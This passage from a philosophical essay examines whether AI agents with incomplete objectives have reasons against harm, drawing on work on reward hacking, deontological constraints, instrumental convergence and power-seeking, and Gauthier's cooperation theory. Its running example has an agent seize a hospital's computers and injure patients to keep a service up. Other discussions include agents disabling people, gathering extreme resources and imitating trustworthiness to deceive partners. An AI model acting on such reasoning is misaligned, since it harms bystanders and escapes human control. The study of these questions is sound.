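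Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, these can reach about 7.1 each when the other two fall to zero, for a total of only 14.1. When the system starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility first rises and then falls, so designers who looked only at early results would have seen only the improvement.

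The theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed. If the robot could hold constant every feature the objective omits, gains on a suitable objective would be real gains, but it would have to protect a large and unknown set of things. The person could instead revise the objective at regular intervals to mention whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The robot also must not interfere with the revisions.

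The harm an incomplete objective does also depends on how capable the agent is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives were benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the whole world to satisfy it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe from a very capable agent requires a minimum amount of information about what people value. That minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out a single safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes a designer would have to list before reaching one the agent can bring about. If a single outcome takes terabytes to describe and the list runs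 to millions, no designer could supply enough information.

The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is hard to accept in the hospital case, since learning that it is bad to injure patients in one hospital gives some information about other hospitals. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version with known groups of equally good outcomes, and they argue that the amount of information could stay just as large. But the groups are still independent, so the theorem does not cover an agent that learns a general principle about harm.

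They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor objective useful. A weaker version of the agent that could compare suppliers but not break into a hospital's systems would buy the capacity, and people might never notice that its objective left out the patients. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An objective is "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, it favours the one that is really worse. The uptime objective is hackable, but we can't infer from this whether the policy a given agent ends up with is harmful.

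Designers can also go wrong by including too much in the objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose objective gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone to its real goal. Reaching the real goal commits the agent to a long stretch with little reward, so it gets the highest average score by staying at the stepping stone. Similarly, an agent given some reward for holding spare capacity might keep collecting capacity that the service did not need. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that a bad output with only a mediocre score can still hinder training, because the system may stall near it on the way to something better.

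### Constraints and small risks

Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly. A developer who worries that an outcome score might leave something out could forbid certain actions.

The main attraction of an absolute constraint against harming patients is that it holds however much success is worth. An agent that only assigns the harm a penalty of 1,000 refuses the hospital plan when success is worth 100, but accepts it when success is worth 10,000, because the extra fifteen percentage points in the chance of success are then worth 1,500. An agent with the constraint rules out the plan before comparing any scores.

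When harm is uncertain, a constraint is harder to apply than a penalty. If success is worth 100 and harming patients carries a penalty of 1,000, the agent multiplies the penalty by the chance of harm and refuses the plan if that chance is above 1.5%. A constraint needs a rule about how much risk is too much. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers a rule against any action with a nonzero chance of causing serious harm, and points out that virtually every action has one. Buying from the supplier puts extra load on a power grid and could, very improbably, contribute to a blackout. Doing nothing could let the service fail when someone urgently needs it. The rule would therefore forbid all the agent's options. An infinite penalty for harm fails for the same reason, since every option then scores minus infinity.

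A developer could instead permit any action whose risk is below some threshold, such as 1%. D'Alessandro objects that any threshold is arbitrary, and that a threshold rule gives the agent no basis for choosing between two forbidden actions, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. The rule also lets small risks add up. An agent that takes a hundred independent actions, each with a 0.9% chance of injuring someone, never breaks the rule but has about a 60% chance of injuring at least one person. If we treat the hundred actions as one, the rule forbids it, so the verdict depends on how we divide up what the agent does. Philosophers have proposed several theories of how absolute prohibitions should apply to risky actions, but D'Alessandro reports that none has gained wide acceptance.

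### Whether a deontological AI would be safe

D'Alessandro argues that an AI with deontological principles would not necessarily be safe, even if someone solved the problem of risk. He calls an AI morally aligned if plausible moral rules largely guide its behaviour, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot may be safe without being morally aligned if only a few researchers who don't mind its insults can talk to it. Conversely, an AI could cause a catastrophe by following a respectable moral theory.

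His main example starts from the view, common among deontologists, that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. Creating a person causes that person both pain and pleasure. If causing harm is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater, and the benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms, then having children is wrong. An agent with this principle would leave the hospital's computers alone, but it might also object to people having children.

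Such an agent might do more than refuse to help with anything that leads to more births. Deontologists usually hold that an agent must not break moral rules itself, even to stop others from breaking them. But some think an agent should commit a smaller violation now to prevent itself from committing larger ones later. If the AI expected people to use it to help create vast future populations, it might disable those people first. Or it might keep to every constraint and persuade people to stop having children, which could be dangerous if it were extremely persuasive.

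Other kinds of deontology have different problems. Some philosophers who deny that there is more reason to save many people than to save one propose making such choices by a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. D'Alessandro calculates that if an AI had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

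These scenarios require an agent that accepts whatever its moral theory implies. D'Alessandro suspects that most people would take it as evidence against their theory if it condoned extinction, but he thinks we cannot rely on an AI to do the same. His argument is a good reason not to make a general moral theory the agent's final authority. It has less force against a narrow rule, such as one against entering a hospital's systems, because such a rule implies nothing about births. But a narrow rule protects only what it mentions, not the other things an objective might leave out.

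### A separate component for reasons

Another approach is to move moral considerations out of the agent's objective and into a separate component. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that most current designs merge moral and instrumental considerations into a single policy, so nobody can see why the agent made a decision or contest it. Their proposed architecture, GRACE, has a moral module that determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module that picks the most effective action of those types, and a guard that blocks any other action.

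The moral module represents reasons using the philosopher John Horty's logic. In this logic, a reason is the premise of a default, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. Jahn and colleagues give the example of a therapy assistant with a default to protect private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Because his location is private, the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds a default to report such risks, which takes priority over the privacy default.

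Later the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The assistant has one default to follow patients' wishes and another to report harm, and neither has priority over the other. The moral module therefore permits either action and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. Horty designed his logic, which he presents in *Reasons as Defaults*, to allow such conflicts. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of his two ways of deriving obligations from reasons allows both an action and its omission to be obligatory.

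GRACE can thus leave a moral conflict to the part of the agent that looks for effective means. Suppose the agent in the hospital case had one default against injuring patients and another for keeping the service up, with no priority between them. The decision-making module could then choose the hospital plan because it has a 95% chance of success. People have to supply the missing priority, although GRACE lets them see that it is missing and add it. Jahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the guard may be able to judge only with some probability whether an action belongs to a permissible type, which again raises the question of how much risk is acceptable. They have proof-of-concept implementations and plan to evaluate a full version.

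A ranking of defaults also cannot add reasons together. In a paper in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), the philosopher Joris Graff imagines a promise that matters more than disappointing either of two friends but less than disappointing both. Horty's logic needs a separate rule for every such combination. Graff's numeric default logic gives each reason a numerical strength and adds up the strengths for and against an action. A consideration that strengthens or weakens another reason multiplies that reason's strength, and one that cancels the reason multiplies its strength by zero.

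In Graff's example, a self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians who ignored a red light or swerve and injure its passenger. The harm to the passenger has a weight of 1 against swerving, reduced to 0.8 because there are more pedestrians than passengers. The harm to the pedestrians has a weight of 1 in favour of swerving, reduced to 0.4 because they broke the rules. This leaves a net weight of 0.4 against swerving, so the car goes straight on. Graff calls the discount for breaking the rules controversial and uses it only to show how the logic works.

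With numerical weights, several small harms can outweigh a benefit, but a large enough benefit can also outweigh a harm, as with the cost w. Unlike with w, people can see what each consideration contributed. Someone still has to find the right numbers, and *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) uses machine learning to help with this. In the same volume as Graff, Federico Faroldi and Tudor Protopopescu derive what an agent ought to do all things considered using justification logic, whose formulas state both a claim and the reason for it.

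### A normative reason or one more desire

*Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) describes the aim of such designs as getting an agent to do the right thing, in permissible ways, for the right reasons. When the penalty for harm is 20, the agent in the hospital case buys from the supplier. It is not obvious whether this agent has a normative reason to spare the patients or only another preference that its developer gave it.

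On Olson's reduction, the developer has given the agent another desire, and the agent has a reason to buy only in the sense that buying better satisfies its two desires taken together. An absolute constraint is either a desire that always overrides the others or a rule of the agent's role. Putting the rule in a separate module makes it easier to inspect but gives it no more authority.

An objector could reply that the developer can get the number wrong. Suppose she sets the harm cost at 1, the agent takes the capacity, and patients die. She would probably say she had underestimated how much the harm mattered, as an engineer might say he had overestimated the chance of success. If there was something to underestimate, the harm counted against the plan before anyone chose a number, and the number is only an estimate of how much it counted. The reductionist can say she made a mistake if she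 wanted the patients to be safe, because the number served her own desires badly. But if she didn't care about the patients, the reductionist has to say that setting the harm cost at 1 was not a mistake.

The objector need not conclude that the agent itself has a reason to spare the patients. In *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff argues that AI systems now and in the foreseeable future have no moral reasons because they do not share our form of life, though in limited domains they might respond to the morally important features of a situation. If Graff is right, the harm cost gives the agent no moral reason, but it may help people build a system that does what they have reason to want. Jahn and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the agent as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one.

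## Whether almost any goal gives an agent reasons against harm

On a desire-based theory, a developer who gives an agent an aversion to harm gives it a reason to spare the patients. Some desire-based theorists also think that certain reasons may hold for every agent, because acting on them serves whatever the agent wants. If these included reasons against harming people, an agent that wanted only to keep a service running would have a reason to leave the hospital's computers alone, even if no developer had given it an aversion to harm.

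### Schroeder's desire-based theory

Mark Schroeder developed this idea in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). In *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, McPherson identifies the theory's central definition: a fact is a reason for an agent to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of one of the agent's desires. So the fact that there will be dancing at a party gives Ronnie, who likes dancing, a reason to go, and gives Bradley, who can't stand it, a reason to stay away.

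Unlike Olson, who also ties reasons to desires, Schroeder presents his theory in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010) as a form of realism. On his view, facts do count in favour of actions, and the definition explains what their counting in favour consists in. His main argument for the reduction, in *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), is that if reasons consist in ordinary facts, we can explain why reasons cannot differ unless ordinary facts differ too. An error theorist can answer that this connection holds trivially if there are no reasons.

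Morality is hard for any such theory to explain. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, imagines that Katie needs help. Her need seems to give everyone a reason to help her, whatever they want, yet it is hard to believe that everyone has a desire that helping her would serve. Gilbert Harman concluded that moral claims bind only people who have implicitly entered into certain agreements. Foot concluded that moral claims give reasons only to people who care about morality, though she later gave up this view.

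Schroeder resists these conclusions in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007). He argues that a desire is a background condition for having a reason, not part of the reason itself. This allows several desires to support the same reason. For example, Susan wants coffee, and she also wants to talk about philosophy with colleagues, who gather wherever there is coffee. Each desire makes the coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost either one. Schroeder suggests that moral reasons may be an extreme case of this, in which any desire at all would be enough to support them.

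For that to be true, even a very small contribution must be enough to promote a desire. Schroeder argues for this relaxed standard with the example of a driver who wants to be home by six. The first of three routes will get her there in time but is ugly. The second is pretty and gives her an even chance, and the third is equally pretty but certain to make her late. The second route is neither necessary for being home by six nor the best way to do it, but she has some reason to take it because it gives her a chance that the third does not. She would still have some reason if that chance were one percent. If so small a contribution is enough, it is less far-fetched that acting morally promotes nearly any desire.

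### Weight without strength of desire

A reason of this kind seems too weak to matter. Taking the hospital's capacity raises the agent's chance of success by fifteen percentage points, while sparing the patients might raise it by a billionth through some remote chain of events. If a reason's weight depended on how strong the desire was and how well the action promoted it, the reason against harm would be negligible.

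Schroeder denies that weight works this way. He says a weighty reason is one that an agent *ought* to place a lot of weight on in deliberating, and further reasons settle how much. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt. You have a good reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, you have reason to place less weight on what you saw, though the twin's existence is no evidence that Tom is innocent. If their mother says the twin is in Bangkok, you have reason to place less weight on the twin's existence, unless she is a notorious liar.

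This chain of reasons about reasons has to end somewhere, and in Schroeder's book it ends with reasons that everyone who deliberates shares. These shared reasons determine how much weight the patients' injuries have, so an agent cannot make the injuries count for less by not caring. This is the most promising part of the theory for the hospital case, because a desire would explain why the agent has a reason to spare the patients, but the strength of the desire would not limit the strength of the reason.

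### Too many reasons

The relaxed standard also produces unexpected reasons. Schroeder's imaginary cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, so she has a reason to sharpen her axe. The AI agent likewise has a reason to take the hospital's capacity. Schroeder accepts such results and tries to explain why they sound false. When someone tells us that there is a reason to do something, we assume the reason is worth considering, especially if they don't say what it is. "There is a reason for you to eat your car" sounds absurd, but slightly less so once we hear that the car contains the recommended daily amount of iron, and less again if the speaker adds that this is about as poor as a reason can be.

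The explanation is plausible for car-eating. But it works for Lucille only if her reason is very weak, and whether it is depends on the account of weight. The explanation also doesn't address Alex Gregory's objection that too many facts qualify as reasons. The fact that copper conducts electricity helps to explain why more computers would keep the service running, but we would not normally call it a reason to take the hospital's computers.

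McPherson raises the most serious version of the problem. If an action promotes a desire whenever it has any chance of helping to satisfy it, then scratching your ear promotes your desire to get home on time, since it would help in some bizarre scenario. Every consideration may then be a reason for every agent to do everything. In the hospital case, suppose there is a tiny chance that one of the patients will someday repair a cable on which the service depends, and also a tiny chance that one of them will someday cut it. The injuries then help explain both why sparing the patients would promote the agent's objective and why harming them would.

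McPherson concludes that Schroeder needs a notion of promotion that counts moral reasons as reasons without counting everything else, and an argument that this notion is the right one. He doubts there is such a notion. Moral reasons concern particular things, such as people's injuries. Promotion ignores what desires are about, so it would be surprising if loosening it picked out just those reasons.

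In his reply, Schroeder says that such an explosion would also ruin his account of weight. If all deliberators had reasons to do everything, the chain of reasons about weight would never end, and no reason would outweigh any other. He describes the project as a tightrope walk and admits that he does not know whether anyone can complete it. Others think that no one can. Daan Evers argues in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* (2009) that Schroeder fails to show that reasons for every agent would be weighty whatever the agent wants. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2014) raises the worry that the account of weight is vacuous and difficult to repair.

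Schroeder has also retreated from his most ambitious claim. Young children and some animals act for reasons, but it is doubtful that moral reasons apply to them with full force, since they can't appreciate such reasons. So perhaps only moral agents have moral reasons. Moral agents have some social desire, such as to be loved or esteemed, or not to be despised, which they can satisfy by behaving as other people have reason to expect.

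This is a more believable theory of human morality, but it doesn't cover the case at issue, because an agent that wants only to keep the service running has no desire for anyone's esteem. A developer could add that desire, but then the agent's reason to spare the patients would again depend on what the developer put in. An agent that wants only approval may also lack a reason to avoid harms that nobody will notice.

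### Street's Caligula

Other philosophers who tie reasons to an agent's own attitudes do not look for reasons that bind everyone. Sharon Street holds that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from its own values. She uses Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and none of his other values conflicts with this one. Street accepts that he would have no reason to stop torturing people.

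Such characters must meet demanding conditions to be coherent. Street's 2009 essay *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* takes its title from Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets the agonising operation he scheduled, his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. A coherent version of the man would have to stay indifferent during the operation. Similarly, a coherent Caligula could not have a friend whose suffering troubled him. Real people are rarely like this, so Street can say that nearly everyone who tortures has reasons to stop.

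This is less reassuring about machines, because developers need not give them the mixed attachments of a human being. The agent in the hospital case is merely indifferent to the patients, and if Caligula has no reason to stop, it is hard to see how that agent could have one. Street can still say that the rest of us have strong reasons to stop both of them, since those reasons depend on our values, not theirs.

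### The same argument for dangerous means

Schroeder's hope has a well-known pessimistic counterpart in instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. Nick Bostrom argued for it in 2012. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that philosophers had long used arguments of this form to reach welcome conclusions. On a common reading, Kant argues that people of limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls held that people have reason to want certain basic goods whatever their plan of life.

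Bostrom does not assume that an artificial agent will have humanlike limits or goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, but it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected destroying humanity to produce more.

Sharadin reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
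2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

The argument is valid, and nearly everyone accepts the first premise. The second seems obvious, since an agent can use energy for most purposes and trade what it doesn't need. But Sharadin thinks we cannot assess this premise without saying what promotion is.

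One natural view is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to say what we are comparing the action with. Schroeder compares it with doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Stephen Finlay compares the action with not performing it. Suppose that a letter to either the chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and that he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees success, but success would be just as likely if he didn't write to the chair. We could instead compare the chance of success just before and just after the action. But suppose Artie will very probably publish regularly, so that his chance of tenure may already be 91%. Deciding to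 publish only now and then would lower it to 75%, and would therefore count as working against tenure. That seems wrong, since he would have almost no chance if he published nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Instrumental reasons are then also relative to an alternative. Given almost any goal, Brett has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, but this should worry us only if we expect him to face that choice.

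Bostrom's second premise must also specify what acquiring extreme resources is compared with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. But this is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options, and we could prevent that by making moderate resources easy to get. If acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources also promoted almost any goal, that would be dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that it does. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

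The other account defines promotion by fit, so an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the way the goal represents it. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts brings the world closer to that goal. Owning a vast amount of energy does not, unless energy is part of the goal. Bostrom could reply that energy makes a full count more likely, but that reply relies on the first account.

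The harder cases are goals such as calculating pi, where an agent could always use more resources. Sharadin replies that Bostrom has not shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that *having* more resources may be better for such a goal even if *pursuing* them is not, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail disastrously.

The gum example is less decisive than it looks. An agent that wanted to be as certain as possible of getting its gum could use extra resources to guard against a closed shop or a thief, even if they improved its chances only slightly. Sharadin could answer that pursuing those resources has its own risks, but then the dispute is about probabilities in particular cases.

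Sharadin's account of promotion also works against the hopeful argument that almost any goal gives an agent reasons against harm. Taking the hospital's capacity has a 95% chance of keeping the service up, and buying from the supplier has an 80% chance, so taking rather than buying promotes the goal and buying rather than taking does not. On the fit account, preventing injury to a patient brings the world no closer to a goal that mentions only the service. Sharadin's criticism therefore removes a general argument that almost any agent has reason to be dangerous, but it leaves this agent with its reason for the harmful plan and gives it no reason against that plan.

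### Random desires and the pursuit of power

Another way to test claims about almost any goal is to pick goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Each way the world might turn out has a number for how well it satisfies her desires. We give every world's number the same expected value, treat numbers equally far above and below that value as equally likely, and treat the numbers as independent of one another. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

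Gallow proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either action. In the hospital case, random desires are therefore as likely to favour harming the patients as sparing them, so instrumental rationality does not favour either plan.

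With three or more options, or a series of choices, some biases do appear. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The value of an action that might lead to any of several worlds is an average of their values, so it tends to be middling, while an action with one certain result is more likely to be the best or the worst. She also tends to keep her present desires, and to prefer choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait and choose one of four others, and all five are equally likely to be her favourite. She takes today's prize only if she likes it best, so there is an 80% chance that she waits.

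None of this amounts to a general bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. Gallow also observes that something may be useful to have but not rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes so much time and will probably fail.

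Gallow's model gives Sia a separate desire about every possible world, so Sia might love a world with a billion digits of pi and hate one with a billion and one. Real training is unlikely to produce such desires, and Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. His results undermine attempts to infer catastrophe from our ignorance of an agent's goals, but we can learn little from them about agents whose goals we partly know.

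Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to Bostrom's claim. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He drops Gallow's assumption that we can learn nothing about one outcome's value from another's. He assumes only that we have no reason to favour any outcome, that we rule out no set of values in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

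Tarsney offers four definitions of "more power":

- A position gives an agent more power if it allows everything another position allows and something else besides. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose it.
- On a stricter definition, the position must extend the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might. A random agent is then almost certain to choose it, and will accept some cost or risk to get it.
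- A looser definition ignores which outcomes the agent can influence, and compares only how widely it can influence them. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, but not always more likely.
- If the position extends the options in every direction in this looser sense, the agent is again more likely than not to choose it.

On the first definition, survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction, because a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the same outcome as its destruction. The apparent conflict with Gallow comes from different assumptions. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, which it can reach by more than one route, whereas Gallow lets Sia care about the route itself, so no two of her options lead to exactly the same world.

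Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent in the first position can eliminate any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. An agent in the second can raise the chance of any one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first position, which guarantees it a perfect outcome, to the second, which gives it a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless prefers the second, which gives it a half chance of the perfect outcome rather than a third. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on what the agent wants.

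Absolute power is an exception, because no agent of this kind can do better than being able to bring about any outcome for certain, and being able to do nearly that is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks we can learn most from convergence about agents with a real chance of overwhelming power, and perhaps little about agents in a world where many others can resist them. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone at a table would agree to any pizza topping anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

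### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

An agent that cannot overpower others may do best by cooperating with them. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that this gives self-interested agents reason to accept moral limits. Esmaeili's *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) describes how Gauthier starts from Hobbes's Foole, a character in *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him.

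The simplest form of the problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI agents from different companies can each share spare computing capacity or hoard it. If both share, each gets 2 points, and if both hoard, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the hoarder gets 3. Hoarding earns an agent one point more than sharing, whatever the other agent does. A straightforward maximiser therefore hoards, so two of them get 1 point each when they could have had 2 by sharing.

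Gauthier's constrained maximiser shares with partners that it expects to share in return, and hoards otherwise. If all agents can read each other's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximisers get 2 points each when they meet, while a straightforward maximiser never gets more than 1 because nobody shares with it. If agents can't read each other's dispositions at all, a straightforward maximiser can exploit any agent that shares, and constrained maximisers lose their advantage.

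Gauthier thinks people are somewhere in between, or "translucent". Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and suppose that otherwise they both hoard. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser passes for a constrained one and exploits it. If a fraction r of the population is constrained, the average scores are:

- constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
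- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

Constrained maximisers do better on average than straightforward ones only if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r, where p is the chance of recognising a fellow cooperator, q is the chance of falling for an impostor, and r is the constrained share of the population. When half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If p is 80% and q is 20%, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If q rises to 30%, the averages are 1.25 and 1.3, so straightforward maximisers do better. The ratio p/q must exceed 11 when only a tenth of the population is constrained, and it must exceed 2 even when nearly everyone is.

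The benefit of constraint also depends on how many others have already chosen it. With p at 80% and q at 20%, a constrained agent does better only if more than a third of the population is constrained. Below that, each agent does better as a straightforward maximiser, so cooperation may never start. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility that cooperators exploit each other by accident, and still finds Gauthier's argument defective. He suggests that it may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

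Critics also distinguish whether a disposition is useful to have from whether it is rational to act on. Once its partner has committed to sharing, a constrained maximiser would get 3 points by hoarding and only 2 by sharing. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to adopt the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Someone who rejects this step can still agree that a company would profit from building its agent as a constrained maximiser, but will deny that the agent has a reason to share once its partner has committed.

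Even if Gauthier is right, an agent benefits from constraining itself only when the other party has something to give or withhold. The patients give the agent nothing, and no bargain with them would raise its chance of success above the 95% it has under the harmful plan. Suppose the hospital offered spare capacity that would raise the chance to 97%, on condition that the agent left the hospital's other computers alone. If the hospital could tell whether the agent would keep such a promise, the agent would have reason to be the kind of agent that keeps it. But the promise would protect the patients only because the hospital's managers chose to bargain for them.

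Gauthier includes a rule against improving one's own position by worsening someone else's, but he bases it on the benefits of later cooperation, so it does not protect those from whom an agent has nothing to gain. He accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Similarly, Hume wrote in 1751 that if rational creatures lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. Hume could appeal to humanity because he thought that people have some benevolence, which an agent that wants only to keep a service running lacks.

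People could also find it hard to tell whether a far stronger agent is trustworthy. Gauthier's argument requires that people recognise an untrustworthy partner much more often than they mistake it for a trustworthy one. An agent that understood people well enough to imitate a cooperative partner perfectly would reduce p/q to 1, and at that ratio constraint is not advantageous even if everyone else is constrained.

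## The view that means-end rationality is only coherence

On the coherence view, instrumental rationality concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together, much as consistency concerns how its beliefs fit together. Having a goal does not by itself give an agent a reason to do anything, whereas Schroeder and Gauthier treat an agent's goals as a source of reasons for action. Wallace and Kiesewetter call the coherence view the coherentist or structuralist conception and associate it with John Broome, who set it out in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) and answered four commentators in *Responses* (2016). Niko Kolodny also thinks of rationality this way, though he doubts whether we have reason to be coherent.

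Suppose the supplier in the hospital case has sold out, so that the means-end requirement applies. An agent that keeps its objective but refuses to take the hospital's capacity is then incoherent. A coherence theorist agrees that the agent is irrational, but denies that its irrationality shows it had a reason to take the capacity.

### When the requirement applies

An agent is incoherent in this way only if it believes that *intending* the means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows it will hurt. She can pull the tooth without intending the pain, but not without intending to use her instruments. Similarly, the agent has to intend to take the hospital's computers but need not intend the patients' injuries.

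The agent must also believe that it has to form the intention now. Joseph Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), describes a case where he has decided to visit a friend in two hours but hasn't yet chosen between the bus, the underground, a taxi and walking. He is not irrational, because he has time to choose later. An agent with an hour left before the surge could likewise wait to see whether the supplier restocks.

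Uncertain beliefs complicate the requirement further. Suppose someone believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he won't do, but sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think he can still rationally intend to arrive on time, while others say he can only have this as a goal. On either account, an agent that saw a 2% chance of the service surviving unaided could refuse to touch the hospital's computers and go on trying to keep the service up.

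### Narrow and wide scope

Philosophers state the means-end requirement in two ways. Let E stand for "the agent intends the end", B for "the agent believes that intending the means is necessary", and M for "the agent intends the means".

- **Narrow scope:** if E and B, then rationality requires M.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if E and B, then M.

On the narrow form, an agent that has the intention and the belief is rationally required to intend to take the capacity. On the wide form, the requirement covers the whole conditional, so it doesn't require the agent to intend to take the capacity, but only rules out having the intention and the belief without also intending to take it.

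| What the agent does | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to take the capacity | Complies | Complies |
| Gives up keeping the service running | Makes the requirement inapplicable | Complies |
| Stops believing it needs the capacity | Makes the requirement inapplicable | Complies |
| Keeps the end and the belief but refuses the means | Violates it | Violates it |

The wide-scope requirement fits Kant's remark that we can free ourselves from a hypothetical precept by giving up the aim. But an agent can also comply with it by persuading itself, against all the evidence, that the supplier has restocked. Defenders can reply that a separate requirement on beliefs rules this out. An agent that respects its evidence can then stay coherent only by taking the capacity or dropping the objective. The wide-scope requirement favours neither, however badly the plan would injure the patients.

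### The bootstrapping objection

The narrow form causes trouble if we always have reason to do what rationality requires. Raz (2005) points out in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. This is the bootstrapping objection, which Michael Bratman made prominent in his work on intention. If intentions did create reasons, an operator could give an agent a reason to harm patients by assigning it an objective that it could achieve only by harming them.

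Yet, as Raz observes, a murderer who intends to kill but neglects to buy the poison seems irrational in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a worthy end. The wide-scope form appears to explain both intuitions. The murderer is at fault for intending to kill without acting on the intention, and he can correct this by giving up the murder.

Raz argues that the coherence view does not avoid the objection. He thinks that if we have a reason to avoid an incoherent combination, we have a reason to do anything that would get us out of it, whether that is taking the means or giving up the end. The murderer therefore still has some reason to buy the poison, though that reason lapses if he abandons the murder.

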